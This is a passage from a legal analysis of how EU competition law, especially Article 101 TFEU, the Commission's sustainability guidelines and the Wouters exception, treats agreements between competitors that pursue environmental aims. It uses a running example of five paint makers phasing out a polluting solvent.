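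The most important of these reasons is probably the loss of the fair-share condition. The priority of regulation can't explain a complete refusal, because the Commission accepts that agreements may address problems that regulation leaves unsolved.

### Agreements that fall outside Article 101

The European Commission offers firms several other routes. The simplest covers agreements that do not harm price, quantity, quality, choice or innovation, and so fall outside Article 101. Competitors may agree on how they run their own premises, for example by giving up single-use plastics. They may set up a database of suppliers that pay living wages, provided that nobody has to buy from those suppliers and no participant reveals which ones it uses. They may also run a joint campaign about the environmental harm a type of product causes, unless it amounts to joint advertising of specific products.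 The five paint makers could therefore warn the public together about the old solvent, but each would still have to decide alone whether to switch, so the first-mover problem would remain.

Gassler (2023) notes in *The New Sustainability Chapter in the Horizontal Guidelines* that the Commission added another category in the final version. Paragraph 528 covers agreements that aim solely to ensure compliance with sufficiently precise rules in a binding international treaty, where a signatory State has not fully implemented or enforced those rules. The agreement must also require the participants, their suppliers or their distributors to comply with them. The Commission's examples are bans on child labour, on logging certain tropical woods and on using certain pollutants.

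The paint makers could agree to stop using their old solvent if a treaty banned it by name and their government did not enforce the ban. They probably could not do so if the treaty merely obliged States to keep rivers clean, because that obligation does not specify what a paint maker must do.

### Is treaty compliance Wouters under another name?

If timber importers agree to stop buying a tropical wood that a treaty protects, a product disappears from the market and the price of other wood may rise. Yet the agreement is outside Article 101(1), and the importers need not show that furniture buyers gain anything. The Commission's general explanation for this group of agreements is that they do not harm price or choice, which fits this case badly. The agreement seems to fall outside Article 101(1) because of its public aim, as in *Wouters*.

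In *Revised draft Horizontal Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements*, a submission made with the environmental law charity ClientEarth, Holmes (2022) suggests a better explanation, which is that competition rules are not meant to protect competition between businesses that break the law. On this view, the timber importers have nothing to justify. But in *Wouters*, the lawyers and accountants wanted to form an ordinary partnership, and the Bar had to justify stopping them.

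The tests also differ. Firms relying on *Wouters* have to pass all three parts of the Court's test, whereas under paragraph 528 it is enough that States have already chosen the aim and written it into a precise, binding rule that one of them does not fully enforce. Paint makers who wanted to go further than the treaty could not rely on paragraph 528. The category reaches some of the same results as the *Wouters* exception, but it does not let firms choose a public-interest aim for themselves.

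Holmes's explanation would also cover national and EU law, which paragraph 528 does not mention. The European Commission takes a stricter view of those rules when it applies Article 101(3). If EU or national law already obliges each firm to do something, an agreement to do it is not indispensable, because the legislator has decided that each firm must comply individually. The Commission can therefore treat an agreement to obey a poorly enforced treaty more favourably than one to obey a poorly enforced EU regulation. Galli and Santoni argue that the Commission should also protect cooperation on national requirements. The Belgian authority's guidelines of 2 April 2026 protect cooperation on both national and EU rules, as does ACM's Policy Rule.

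### When the aim casts doubt on a restriction by object

A sustainability objective may help an agreement that affects competition even before Article 101(3) is considered. The European Commission accepts that such an objective can prevent the agreement from counting as a restriction by object, in which case an authority has to assess its effects. The parties must substantiate that the objective is the agreement's main object, and the objective must cast reasonable doubt on whether the agreement is, by its very nature, harmful enough to be a restriction by object. The Commission adds in footnotes that the pursuit of the objective must not be uncertain, and that it will take into account whether the parties monitor compliance.

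Competitors restrict competition by object if they use a sustainability aim to disguise price-fixing, market sharing, or limits on output or innovation. They also do so if they agree on how to pass on the extra cost of a standard, or put pressure on outsiders to stop selling products that do not meet it. The Commission cites its 2021 *Car Emissions* decision to show that the same applies if they agree to develop cleaner technology only as far as the law requires. Paint makers who agree only on the solvent have a reasonable chance of having their agreement assessed by its effects, but they would lose that chance if they also agreed to add €1 to the price.

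The passage could make it easier to rely on *Wouters*, although the Commission does not discuss this. The exception is not available for restrictions by object, so an aim that keeps an agreement out of that category removes one obstacle. The parties would still have to persuade a court that the exception is open to ordinary competitors.

### The soft safe harbour

The European Commission gives its most detailed guidance on sustainability standards, under which competitors agree to meet certain requirements. They might phase out a polluting process, use packaging that is easier to recycle or give farm animals more space. An agreement that limits output of the product concerned does not qualify, which would probably have excluded the Dutch coal plan. A standard is unlikely to harm competition appreciably if it meets all six conditions of the soft safe harbour:

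| Condition | What it would mean for the five paint makers |
|---|---|
| The procedure is transparent and open to all interested competitors | Other paint makers can take part in choosing the standard |
| Firms outside the agreement have no obligation to comply | They can go on selling paint with the old solvent |
| Participants may apply higher standards | The standard can bind the five firms, but any of them can use a still cleaner solvent |
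| Participants exchange only the sensitive information that the standard objectively requires | They do not discuss prices or sales plans |
| Access to the result is effective and non-discriminatory | A sixth firm can adopt the standard and use its label later |
| Price does not rise or quality fall significantly, or the participants' combined market share is at most 20% | Either the extra €1 is insignificant, or the five firms are small |

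In its 2022 draft, the Commission required a system for monitoring compliance and offered no market-share alternative to the condition on price and choice. It later dropped the monitoring requirement and added the 20% threshold as an alternative to that condition. According to Gassler, the threshold applies to the firms' sales of all products in the relevant market, including those the standard does not cover.

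The first five conditions should be easy enough to meet, but it is unclear what would meet the price condition. The Commission says only that whether a price increase is significant depends on the product and the market, and Little and colleagues criticise it for not explaining further. An extra €1 is 2% of the price of a €50 tin of paint and 20% of the price of a €5 tin.

The market-share alternative is of little use to firms with a serious first-mover problem. If the paint makers have only a fifth of the market, their customers can switch to other firms. The Commission makes a similar point about an agreement between two of ten washing-machine producers to abandon their more polluting models, since buyers could switch to the other eight.

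Its examples of agreements that would be lawful under Article 101(1) avoid this difficulty. None of the following three combines high market coverage with a significant price increase. In one, all the makers of breakfast cereal agree to cut the excess material in their boxes from about 15% to no more than 3%, and the wholesale price falls by about 0.5%. In another, fruit traders sell fairly traded fruit at a higher price, but their market shares are between 12% and 20% and they still sell other fruit. In a third, firms that sell 85% of the clothing in the EU agree to buy only from producers that respect minimum wage levels. The estimated effect on clothing prices ranges from −0.5% to +0.8%, which is not statistically different from zero, so the agreement has no appreciable effect and falls outside the ban.

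A standard that fails one of the safe harbour's six conditions is not presumed to restrict competition, but the parties must assess its effects in full. The Commission can still intervene against a standard that meets all six, for example if several standards together cause a significant rise in prices.

### What buyers must receive in return

If an agreement does restrict competition, the parties need the exemption in Article 101(3). The European Commission requires that buyers in the relevant market, as a group, end up no worse off. It recognises three kinds of benefit, which the parties can add together.

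Individual use value benefits come from using the product. Organic vegetables may taste better, and a more concentrated detergent may be cheaper because it costs less to transport. Individual non-use value benefits come from the buyer's concern for others. Someone may pay more for furniture from a sustainably managed forest even though it is no more comfortable. The parties can measure this value with surveys, as ACM did in the chicken case. The Commission warns that people's answers may differ from what they do in shops, and wants surveys to account for social norms and what respondents expect others to do.

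Collective benefits reach society at large, whether or not the buyers care about them. The parties must describe these benefits, provide evidence for them, define who receives them, and show that the buyers substantially overlap with the beneficiaries or form part of them. The parties must then show that the buyers' share of these benefits, together with any use and non-use value, outweighs the harm the buyers suffer. Later benefits also count, but the parties must discount them.

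Cleaner petrol meets the overlap requirement because drivers breathe the same air as other citizens. Clothes made from cotton that needs less water and fertiliser probably do not meet it, because the benefit arises where the cotton grows and the buyers live elsewhere. European buyers' concern for those places would then count only as non-use value, up to the amount they are willing to pay for it.

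The paint makers have enough overlap, since their buyers are a tenth of the people who live along the rivers, but a tenth of the benefit is too little to cover the buyers' cost. In the notation used earlier for ACM's test, buyers bear a cost *C* and receive a fraction *s* of the benefit *B* to society. If *V* is the use and non-use value to buyers, the Commission requires that *V* + *sB* be at least *C*. Here *C* is €10 million and *sB* is €3 million, so *V* must be at least €7 million, or 70 cents on each of the ten million tins. A survey would have to separate what buyers would pay for other people's sake from what they would pay for their own cleaner river, or the firms would count the same benefit twice.

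A high *V* can also be a problem. If buyers would pay the full extra euro, a firm could probably switch alone, and the Commission says that agreements are generally not indispensable where there is demand for sustainable products. The paint makers therefore have their best chance if buyers value the cleaner paint at between 70 cents and €1. This range is as wide as the buyers' share of the collective benefit, 30 cents a tin, so it shrinks as the benefit spreads to more people who do not buy paint. The upper limit is not strict, because the Commission accepts that even where there is demand, firms may need an agreement to stop rivals from free-riding on the cost of launching a sustainable product, or to reach an efficient scale.

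The Commission uses washing machines as its example of an agreement that restricts competition but qualifies for the exemption. Producers with almost the whole market agree to phase out their least efficient models, which make up about 35% of sales. People who used to buy those models pay at least €40 to €70 more, but the machines last at least five years and the average buyer recovers the increase within one to two years through lower electricity and water bills. An advertising campaign has already failed, so the producers can argue that nothing milder would work. Cleaner air and water add to the benefits, but buyers would be better off even if these were not counted. Cuts in carbon emissions that the EU trading system already caps do not add to the benefits, and ACM treated carbon dioxide the same way in the coal case.

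An agreement like this does not show that collective benefits can save an agreement that would otherwise fail. Competition Policy International (2022) published a criticism of the draft Guidelines for ruling out benefits to consumers in markets that did not substantially overlap with the one concerned. The Commission kept the overlap requirement in the final version. Galli and Santoni report that its 2001 guidelines were more generous, allowing a benefit to society as a whole to outweigh the harm to the buyers.

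### The guidance letters

Since 2004, companies that are unsure about a plan have been able to ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter if the plan raises a novel or unresolved question. According to A&L Goodbody's *A turning point for sustainability cooperation under competition law*, the Commission issued no letters until 2020, when it issued two about cooperation in health care during the pandemic. In 2022 it made letters somewhat easier to obtain and signalled that it would use them for sustainability agreements.

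Accounts differ on how much protection a letter gives. Stibbe's *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements*, published just after the Commission finished revising the Guidelines, reports that the Commission, unlike ACM, did not promise to refrain from fines. Galli and Santoni say that the Commission and several national authorities rule out fines for firms that follow their guidance in good faith.

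Accounts also differ on whether any company asked for guidance. Karagiannis and colleagues write that almost two years after the Guidelines took effect, the Commission's competition department had received no requests for guidance under the new provisions. They call this an "apparent policy failure". De Brauw's *Antitrust and ESG* (2025) reports that companies "seemed" to have submitted no sustainability plans for almost three years after the 2022 change. Yet the European Commission's *Commission issues guidance on sustainability deal to cut CO₂ emissions in EU ports* states that APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk group, filed a request in December 2024.

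The most likely explanation is that outsiders did not know about the request until the Commission announced its answer on 9 July 2025. If so, the statement that the department had received no requests is only slightly wrong, since one known request in the first two years is still very few.

Karagiannis and colleagues attribute the lack of interest mainly to the risk that multinational firms face in other countries, especially the United States. Events in 2025 make this plausible. De Brauw reports that truck manufacturers had to end a partnership with California's air regulator after an investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission. In Brazil, the competition authority suspended an agreement by soybean traders not to buy from recently deforested parts of the Amazon. If foreign law is the main obstacle, a wider Wouters exception in Europe would not help these companies much.

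A shortage of requests is weaker evidence about the Guidelines themselves, because firms do not need permission to go ahead, and a standard that clearly fits the soft safe harbour raises no novel question. Some firms may also prefer to approach a national authority, such as the Belgian one, which cleared an initiative on living wages in the banana supply chain in March 2023.

APM Terminals wanted port operators to jointly buy battery-electric vehicles for moving containers and to agree on minimum technical specifications. Most container-moving vehicles run on diesel, and the electric ones are more expensive and use incompatible chargers. The Commission had no objection, provided that operators could still buy independently, capped the volume they pooled, and exchanged only the sensitive information they needed. The guidance applies for five years in the European Economic Area. The Commission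 relied mainly on information from the company, and at first announced the result only in a press release, as Slaughter and May's *EC issues guidance on sustainability agreement to reduce CO2 emissions* noted.

The other letter of 2025 concerned BMW, Mercedes, thyssenkrupp and Volkswagen, which planned to negotiate jointly for licences to patents on technologies such as 5G and WiFi. The Commission thought harm to competition unlikely, partly because the group would probably account for no more than 15% of demand for the patents. Better connected cars may save energy, but the environmental link is indirect. Both plans were meant to make purchasing or licensing more efficient, so neither letter shows how the Commission would treat an agreement that leaves buyers worse off.

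### What legislators have allowed

Under the Guidelines, a sustainability agreement that public authorities merely encourage is still subject to Article 101, but firms are not liable if the authorities compel them to make it. Legislators can also change the conditions for an exemption, and some have.

The EU legislator has created a sustainability exception for farming. Article 210a of the regulation on agricultural markets allows producers to agree among themselves or with other firms in the supply chain to restrict competition, if this is indispensable to a sustainability standard higher than the law requires. Mondaq's *New EU antitrust guidelines for food agri sustainability agreements* points out that the article does not require consumers to receive a fair share of the benefits. The article therefore resembles the Wouters exception in requiring a public aim and necessity but not compensation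 for buyers. However, it covers only agricultural products and aims that the legislator has defined.

In July 2025, in its first opinion under Article 210a, the Commission approved a plan by producers of organic and other environmentally certified wine in the Occitanie region of France to agree with their buyers on indicative prices. According to De Brauw, the prices would cover the cost of production plus a margin of up to 20%, for six grape varieties and over two years. Sustainable producers were earning less than conventional ones and might otherwise have gone back to conventional methods. If the five paint makers had agreed on prices in the same way, they would almost certainly have restricted competition by object. Steptoe's *Guidance in uncharted territory* explains that the wine opinion was not one of the informal guidance letters, so it is not evidence that the Commission has relaxed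 its general approach.

Austria changed the fair-share condition in its own competition statute in 2021. Consumers now count as receiving a fair share if the benefits of an agreement "contribute substantially to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy". Galli and Santoni explain that these benefits can arise in other markets and even outside Austria, but that social benefits do not qualify. If cleaner rivers were a substantial enough contribution, the paint makers would no longer need to find the missing €7 million, but they would still have to meet the other conditions. The statute cannot change Article 101, so an agreement that affects trade between Member States must also satisfy the EU conditions.

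Greece went further in 2022 and allowed its competition authority to issue a "no-action letter" for a restrictive agreement on any public-interest ground. The letter is not binding and, like a Dutch promise not to investigate, rests on enforcement discretion.

The United Kingdom has used guidance instead of a new statute. Its Competition and Markets Authority published the *Green Agreements Guidance* in 2023, which covers environmental agreements, including those on climate change, but not agreements with other social aims. For climate agreements, the authority is willing to count the benefits to all UK consumers, not only to those who buy the product. British paint makers that agreed to cut their carbon emissions could therefore rely on benefits that the Commission would mostly disregard. If they also sold paint in the EU, they would still need to satisfy Article 101.

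## Do the Treaties and the case law support a wider reading of Wouters?

The Commission's Guidelines do not bind the courts, so a company could still ask a judge to apply the Wouters exception to an environmental agreement. Holmes (2020), in *Climate change, sustainability, and competition law*, noted that no court had yet tested the idea, so scholars have had to argue from the text of the Treaties and from cases about pension funds, lawyers and swimmers.

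Holmes, a judge at the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal when he wrote the article, wants more room for environmental agreements. He thinks the *Wouters* exception could cover them but generally prefers Article 101(3). Bellis (2023), in *The Undue Reliance on Article 101(3) TFEU*, by contrast considers *Wouters* "a more promising avenue" for benefits that reach society at large.

Loozen (2019), in *Strict competition enforcement and welfare*, objects to both. Loozen identifies four proposals for a more flexible Article 101 and disputes them all. The first is that authorities count sustainability under Article 101(3) by using a broad idea of welfare. The second is that they count it there only if figures show a net gain. The third is that they weigh it under Article 101(1), through *Wouters*. The fourth is that the government declares a private initiative binding on everyone.

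### Must competition law protect the environment?

Under Article 11 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, environmental protection requirements "must be integrated into the definition and implementation" of the Union's policies and activities. Article 37 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a similar duty, and Article 7 of the Treaty requires the Union to keep its policies consistent with one another. Holmes points out that none of these provisions makes an exception for competition policy. Citing the legal scholar Nowag, he adds that the Member States underlined the word "all" in a draft of Article 11. He concludes that when sustainability and economic goals conflict, an authority has to weigh them and look for a proportionate result.

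The argument has some force against the Commission's way of counting benefits. In the paint makers' case, cleaner rivers are worth €30 million a year, but €27 million of that goes to people who don't buy the paint, and that €27 million doesn't count towards the buyers' fair share. It is not obvious that an authority has integrated environmental protection into its work if it leaves out nine-tenths of an environmental gain.

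But a duty to integrate environmental protection does not specify where in Article 101 an authority should weigh it. An authority can consider the environment when it decides whether an agreement is a restriction by object, when it applies Article 101(3), or when it chooses which cases to pursue. ACM counted the value of cleaner air in the coal case, and the agreement still failed. Galli and Santoni accept that the Treaties forbid an authority to treat the environment as irrelevant, but in their view the authority must still work within the structure of Article 101, and other areas of EU law should define environmental goals.

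Galli and Santoni list duties similar to the one in Article 11 for gender equality, employment, health, non-discrimination and animal welfare. If Article 11 were enough to take environmental agreements out of Article 101(1), those duties might do the same for agreements on wages or farming. Article 12 also requires the Union, in somewhat weaker words, to take consumer protection into account, and consumers would pay for the cleaner paint.

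At one point Holmes quotes Article 11 as covering the "definition and interpretation" of policies, but the Treaty's word is "implementation". The difference matters because "interpretation" would be close to an instruction to judges on how to read Article 101.

According to Holmes, Nowag distinguishes avoiding conflicts between environmental and competition policy from actively balancing the two. Holmes believes the Treaties require balancing. Nowag is more cautious about Article 11 and, in a passage that Holmes quotes, calls it "a misunderstanding" to think that the article makes sustainability a goal of competition law. He compares the article to the rights of defence, which an authority has to take into account whatever the case is about.

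The EU courts have also been cautious. Galli and Santoni cite a review by Iacovides and Stylianou of 4,048 decisions, opinions and speeches from 1960 to 2022. Where sustainability was relevant, the Commission endorsed it as a goal of competition law in 83% of decisions, and the EU courts in only 29%.

The integration duty helps with the first part of the *Wouters* test, which requires a legitimate aim. The Court accepted fair and healthy sport as such an aim, and a judge could hardly deny that status to environmental protection, which the Treaties mention expressly. But the duty does not show that five competitors may pursue this aim by agreement, or that they may do so without giving their customers anything in return.

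### Do collective labour agreements offer a precedent?

Albany International, a Dutch textile company, refused to pay into its industry's pension fund. Employers and trade unions had set up the fund by collective agreement, and the government had made membership compulsory. In *Albany* (1999), the Court of Justice held that an agreement of this kind falls outside Article 101(1) because of its nature and purpose. Collective agreements inevitably restrict competition to some extent, and their social aims "would be seriously undermined" if Article 101(1) applied to them.

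The Court reached this result by reading the Treaty as a whole. Holmes argues that the same reasoning could apply to sustainability agreements, and that the case for them is arguably stronger because the Treaties expressly mention sustainable development and improving the environment.

However, the Court in *Albany* could rely on specific Treaty provisions as well as a general social objective. Those provisions required the Commission to promote collective bargaining and to develop a dialogue between management and labour that could lead to agreements. The environmental provisions mainly direct the EU institutions to protect the environment, and they do not encourage agreements between competitors.

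A year later, in *Pavlov* (2000), the Court treated this difference as decisive. It refused to extend *Albany* to a pension scheme for self-employed medical specialists in the Netherlands because the Treaty did not encourage members of the liberal professions to conclude collective agreements on their working conditions. Holmes notes that the Court did extend *Albany* in *FNV Kunsten* (2014), to service providers in a situation comparable to that of employees. But this extension stays close to the original idea, since such people sell their labour much as employees do.

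Applying *Albany* would also give firms more freedom than many supporters of environmental agreements want. The Court did not ask whether the pension agreement was proportionate, and a collective agreement on wages is an agreement on a price. If environmental agreements received the same treatment, the paint makers could presumably fix the price of paint as long as they did so to protect rivers. Holmes himself prefers Article 101(3) partly because it contains a proportionality test.

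There is also a practical difference. Unions and employers want opposite things, so each side limits what the other can get, but nobody represents the buyers when the paint makers meet.

### Can ordinary competitors rely on the wording of *Wouters*?

The Court's statement in *Wouters* (2002) about restrictions on freedom of action covered agreements between undertakings as well as decisions by their associations, and did not confine the rule to professional bodies. Holmes also asks why, if *Meca-Medina* extended *Wouters* to rules that protect athletes' health, a court should not extend it to the environment, which has a similar status in the Treaties.

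Bellis, a competition lawyer in Brussels, thinks that an agreement to cut carbon emissions fits better under *Wouters* than under Article 101(3), because its aim is not economic. While firms still had to notify their agreements, the Commission applied the four conditions of Article 101(3) fairly loosely. In 2004 it issued guidelines that turned the conditions into an economic test of whether firms pass efficiency gains on to consumers. According to Bellis, the Commission has not based any individual decision on Article 101(3) since then, so its 2023 Guidelines refer companies to a provision that has become "a dead letter".

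This probably overstates the decline of Article 101(3). Companies now have to apply it themselves, ACM used it to assess real agreements, and the Court of Justice examined its conditions in detail in *Superleague*. Still, Bellis is right that a test based on gains for buyers is poorly suited to an agreement like the paint makers'.

The best reply to the argument from wording is that the Court was dealing with bodies that regulate an activity, and the paint makers do not regulate one. Right after its broad statement, the Court turned to the context of the Bar's decision and the need for rules on professional ethics and supervision. A bar association has to write rules of some kind, and swimmers need a common list of banned substances. Holmes similarly suggests that the doctrine could cover restrictions "necessary to carry out an environmental regulatory task".

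This limit is less clear than it looks. A statute had given the Dutch Bar its task, but the Court also applied the exception to the governing bodies of swimming, which had no such statute. If a private federation can have a regulatory role without a statute, a trade association that sets environmental standards for its whole industry might claim one too. Monti and Mulder (2017), in *Escaping the clutches of EU competition law*, thought that both ACM and the Commission took too narrow a view of private sustainability initiatives, but they also found the case law ambiguous and inconsistent. In 2026, the Court returned to the question of who may rely on the exception.

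The exception also has no basis in the text of Article 101, which is another reason for caution. *Agreements That Mitigate Climate Change and the Prohibition of Anticompetitive Agreements*, a thesis on the website of the Norwegian competition authority, infers from this that courts must read the exception narrowly. It cites an opinion by Advocate General Rantos, one of the Court's legal advisers, in a case about the International Skating Union.

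The requirement that consumers receive a fair share, however, is in the Treaty itself. Suppose the polluted rivers all ran through another country, so that the paint makers' customers received nothing for their €10 million. Unless those customers valued cleaner foreign rivers enough to pay for them, the agreement would fail under the Commission's Guidelines, and probably under ACM's more lenient Policy Rule. It could still pass on a general reading of *Wouters* if a court thought €10 million a reasonable price for €30 million worth of clean water.

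Article 101(3) would still be needed for restrictions by object and for agreements with purely economic benefits. But firms with an environmental aim would most want to avoid its consumer condition when their agreement raised prices without compensating any of the buyers who paid more.

Holmes suspects that the outcome depends largely on how sympathetic judges are to the aim. He contrasts the anti-doping rules, which fell outside Article 101(1), with a restructuring of the Irish beef industry, which did not. But the beef processors had agreed to reduce capacity, which the Court treated as a restriction by object, so the exception would not have been available however sympathetic the judges were to the aim.

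Courts could also answer Bellis's complaint by reading Article 101(3) more broadly. In May 2025, in a case about football agents, Advocate General Emiliou argued that non-economic benefits can count under that article if they have tangible positive effects on the relevant market or on markets strictly connected to it. He also defined consumers broadly, potentially including anyone exposed to the activity. Galli and Santoni think this would make it easier to show that the people who pay overlap with those who benefit. His opinion does not bind the Court, but his approach would at least keep a consumer condition.

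### Should firms act when legislatures do not?

Environmental damage continues while governments deliberate, and Holmes thinks the climate emergency makes it urgent to let firms act together. One of his examples is the discount supermarket Lidl, which decided to sell only Fairtrade bananas in Germany. Its competitors did not follow, it lost sales, and it reversed the decision eight months later. He also describes a plan to protect fish stocks that nearly failed because one large buyer feared competition law. Holmes, de Stefano and colleagues (2020) make a similar complaint in *Competition Policy and Environmental Sustainability*, a paper for the International Chamber of Commerce, and blame fear of strict or unpredictable enforcement even more than the law itself.

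The obvious objection is that the paint makers would be deciding that buyers should pay €10 million a year for cleaner rivers, and buyers who disagreed could not vote them out. Loozen wants the State to strengthen environmental regulation where it is too weak. Galli and Santoni add that governments have better tools, such as taxes on less sustainable products, subsidies for more sustainable ones, and stricter product standards.

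Loozen (2022) derives the objection from what competition law protects. People in a market choose between products on all their qualities, and competition law protects that process for every quality except those that public norms regulate. On this view, rivals who agree how green their paint will be take a choice away from buyers, much as they would if they agreed on the price. Loozen concludes that "green antitrust is a no-go". The exception for public norms suggests, though, that even a strict critic might accept an agreement to comply with an existing rule.

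Claassen and Gerbrandy (2018), in *Doing Good Together*, try to answer the democratic objection. They argue that if one firm sells only the more expensive green paint, its customers can buy from another, but if every firm does so, customers have no real alternative. The firms are then exercising a kind of coercion that needs public justification, as it would if a government did the same. An agreement usually has to cover most of the market to solve the first-mover problem, so agreements that solve it will usually be coercive in this sense.

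How much an agreement coerces consumers depends partly on what alternatives they have. Shoppers who disliked the Chicken of Tomorrow could have looked for another kind of shop or bought other meat, and an authority has to examine such alternatives anyway when it defines the market. By the same reasoning, an agreement among firms with a fifth of the market, as in the soft safe harbour, involves little coercion.

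Claassen and Gerbrandy propose a three-stage procedure. The firms first agree on a standard and assess its effects on consumers and on the public interest. A competition authority or a court then reviews the agreement. If the result is controversial enough, parliament and government can pass a law overruling both the firms and the authority. Claassen and Gerbrandy treat parliament's silence as tacit consent, so in their view a decision can be legitimate even though no elected body took it, as long as an elected body could have reversed it.

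The appeal to tacit consent is the weakest part of the proposal. The firms acted because the legislature had not. A parliament too divided to ban a solvent may also be too divided to help the people who want to keep buying it, so its failure to intervene may not mean that it consents.

A national parliament also has limited power over Article 101. *Non-competition interests are no competition for 'Market Europe'* (Gerbrandy and Fransen, 2017) describes how economic rules moved to the European level while social policy largely stayed with the Member States. After the coal and chicken cases, neither ACM nor the Dutch government could solve the problem by departing from the European standard. This complicates the advice to leave matters to legislatures, because a national parliament cannot exempt firms from EU law even if it wants them to cooperate. Gerbrandy and Fransen see weighing economic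 against other interests as inherently political and suggest combining legal and political solutions at both levels.

Critics also doubt that authorities and judges have a workable method for comparing clean rivers with the price of paint. Claassen and Gerbrandy reply that courts often compare unlike things, such as the European internal market and human rights. The *Wouters* test already requires this kind of comparison. But a sound method would not address the objection that unelected firms had chosen the policy.

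### Conditions that would narrow the exception

A court that saw merit on both sides could accept environmental aims under *Wouters* but attach conditions. Colangelo's *The EU Commission's Guidelines on Horizontal Cooperation Agreements* reports the criticism that the strict approach leaves too little room for firms to complement regulation, which lends this some support. Most of the possible conditions come from other parts of the debate, so applying them under *Wouters* would be new.

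One condition would be an existing policy target, which ACM required under Article 101(3) in its 2021 draft. A stricter condition would be a precise and binding rule, as in the Commission's category of agreements that enforce treaties. Claassen and Gerbrandy suggest lighter scrutiny where the government helped to prepare an agreement, or where campaign groups are involved and monitor it. The State could also make the firms' standard compulsory, the last of the four proposals that Loozen disputes.

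To compare these conditions, suppose the five paint makers supply almost the whole market and agree to stop selling paint with the old solvent from 2028. Each remains free to set its own prices, and a court treats the agreement as a restriction by effect. The solvent is legal, but the government has a target of halving the amount of it in rivers by 2030, which the phase-out would be just enough to achieve. Buyers lose €7 million a year on balance and would not pay extra to benefit other people, so the agreement fails the Commission's fair-share test and needs the *Wouters* exception.

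| Condition for using *Wouters* | What the court would ask | Result for the paint makers |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the usual test | Is a joint phase-out necessary and proportionate? | Lawful, if a label or some other milder measure would not work as well |
| A regulatory task | Does the standard come from a body that regulates the activity? | Unlawful, because the five firms only make paint |
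| An existing policy target | Has a public authority already chosen the goal? | Lawful if also necessary and proportionate, but only as far as the target goes |
| A precise, binding rule | Does the law already prohibit the solvent? | Unlawful, because a target for rivers does not ban a product |
| Public participation | Did the government or campaign groups take part? | Lighter scrutiny if they did, but no guaranteed result |
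| Adoption by the State | Has the government made the phase-out compulsory? | The firms are obeying the law, so the question is whether the State may adopt the measure |

The policy target seems the most promising condition, because an elected government has chosen the aim and the firms only help to achieve it. Under this condition, the paint makers could not phase out a second solvent unrelated to the target, and they would still have to show that a joint phase-out was necessary.

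This condition has two weaknesses. First, a target for rivers does not settle who should pay to meet it. If farmers use the same solvent and could achieve the same reduction for €2 million a year, the paint makers have chosen an expensive solution and made their customers pay for it. ACM's requirement that an agreement contribute efficiently to the goal would help, and a court could consider efficiency in the same way when it tests necessity. Second, the condition gives up much of the argument that firms should act where legislatures fail. If parliament is too divided to set any target, the paint makers get no protection, although their agreement may be most useful to the rivers in that situation.

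Public participation is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Officials may support whatever an industry offers them, and official support has not protected agreements. Gerbrandy and Fransen describe a Dutch agreement under which energy companies would disclose where their coal came from, because of concerns about working conditions and child labour in some mines. The Foreign Ministry was a party, but ACM indicated in an informal opinion that such disclosure was against competition law.

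Participation would be worth more if it continued after the firms had signed. Claassen and Gerbrandy cite Balleisen's review of decades of research on industry self-regulation. Balleisen argues that self-regulation works best when public agencies require firms to report, publish the firms' performance, inspect them periodically, support independent watchdogs, and keep the power to impose stricter rules. The paint makers would then have to publish their solvent use, and the environment ministry could step in if it did not fall.

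Adoption by the State offers the firms more certainty, since a company is not liable under Article 101 for conduct that national law fully compels. But a Member State may not deprive the competition rules of their useful effect, for instance by requiring or reinforcing a forbidden agreement. The government would do better to make the decision itself than to approve whatever the paint makers had agreed. Monti and Mulder warned in 2017 that the Dutch government's plan at the time to encourage private initiatives might still be subject to EU competition or internal market rules.

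Bellis would go further and give every industry something like the exception for farming, which has no fair-share condition. He wants the Commission to revise the sustainability chapter of its Guidelines before 2035, when the two regulations they accompany expire. The Commission could make the Guidelines more generous, but it could not extend an equivalent of the farming exception to other industries by guidance alone, because the EU legislator adopted that exception.

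None of these conditions would compensate the buyers, who would still be €7 million a year worse off. A legislature could impose the same loss without compensation by banning the solvent, but the buyers could vote against its members at the next election. Under *Wouters*, the closest substitute for that vote is a court's judgment on whether the paint makers went too far.

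## What have the Court's judgments since 2023 settled?

Many of the arguments about a wider Wouters exception were made before December 2023, when the European Court of Justice began to revisit the subject in a series of football cases, three of them in 2026. The Court has ruled out the exception for restrictions by object, but it has also rejected several limits that opponents of a wider reading relied on. None of these cases was about the environment, so applying them to the paint makers takes some inference.

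### Why restrictions by object come first

FIFA and UEFA, which govern football worldwide and in Europe, required new club competitions to have their approval. They also ran their own competitions and had no transparent and objective criteria for approving new ones. In *European Superleague Company* (2023), the Court held that such approval rules restrict competition by object.

Paragraph 183 of the judgment sets out the three-part test for the exception, and in paragraph 186 the Court held that this test does not apply to restrictions by object. The Court reasoned that good intentions and legitimate aims do not decide whether conduct breaches Article 101(1), so they cannot bring conduct that is harmful by its nature within the exception.

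The Court gave a more substantial reason in a 2024 judgment on FIFA's transfer rules, and repeated it in *CD Tondela* in April 2026: the harm from a restriction by object is "too great for it to be regarded as justified and proportionate". So if five firms fix a price and spend the proceeds on restoring a river, a court applying the exception will not weigh the restoration against the harm from the price-fixing, however large the benefit.

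A court therefore considers the Wouters exception only after it has ruled out a restriction by object. Firms with an environmental aim may lose at that first step, before anyone has assessed the environmental benefit.

### A pact between football clubs

*CD Tondela* concerned a no-poach agreement, in which employers promise not to hire each other's workers. According to the law firm Ashurst, it was the Court's first judgment on a standalone agreement of this kind. On 12 March 2020 the Portuguese football league suspended its season because of the pandemic, with ten fixtures left in each of the top two divisions. On 7 April the presidents of the First Division clubs announced that no club would hire a player who unilaterally ended his contract because of the pandemic. Second Division clubs joined them the next day.

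The Portuguese competition authority suspended the pact in May 2020 and found in 2022 that the pact restricted competition by object. The clubs appealed, and the Portuguese court asked the Court of Justice whether the Wouters exception could apply.

In paragraphs 70 and 71 of *CD Tondela*, the Court refused to equate the clubs' pact with the rules of a governing body. Their league regulates professional football under powers delegated by the national federation, but the clubs themselves had originally adopted the pact. The Court made these remarks in its analysis of restrictions by object, where they counted against the clubs.

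The exception could still apply to the clubs. The authority and the Commission had argued that it covers only conduct that might take the form of an association's rules, but the Court disagreed in paragraph 95. Its case law refers to agreements between undertakings as well as decisions by associations, so the form of the coordination does not matter. Keeping competitions regular was a legitimate aim, and the Portuguese court would have to decide whether the pact was necessary and proportionate.

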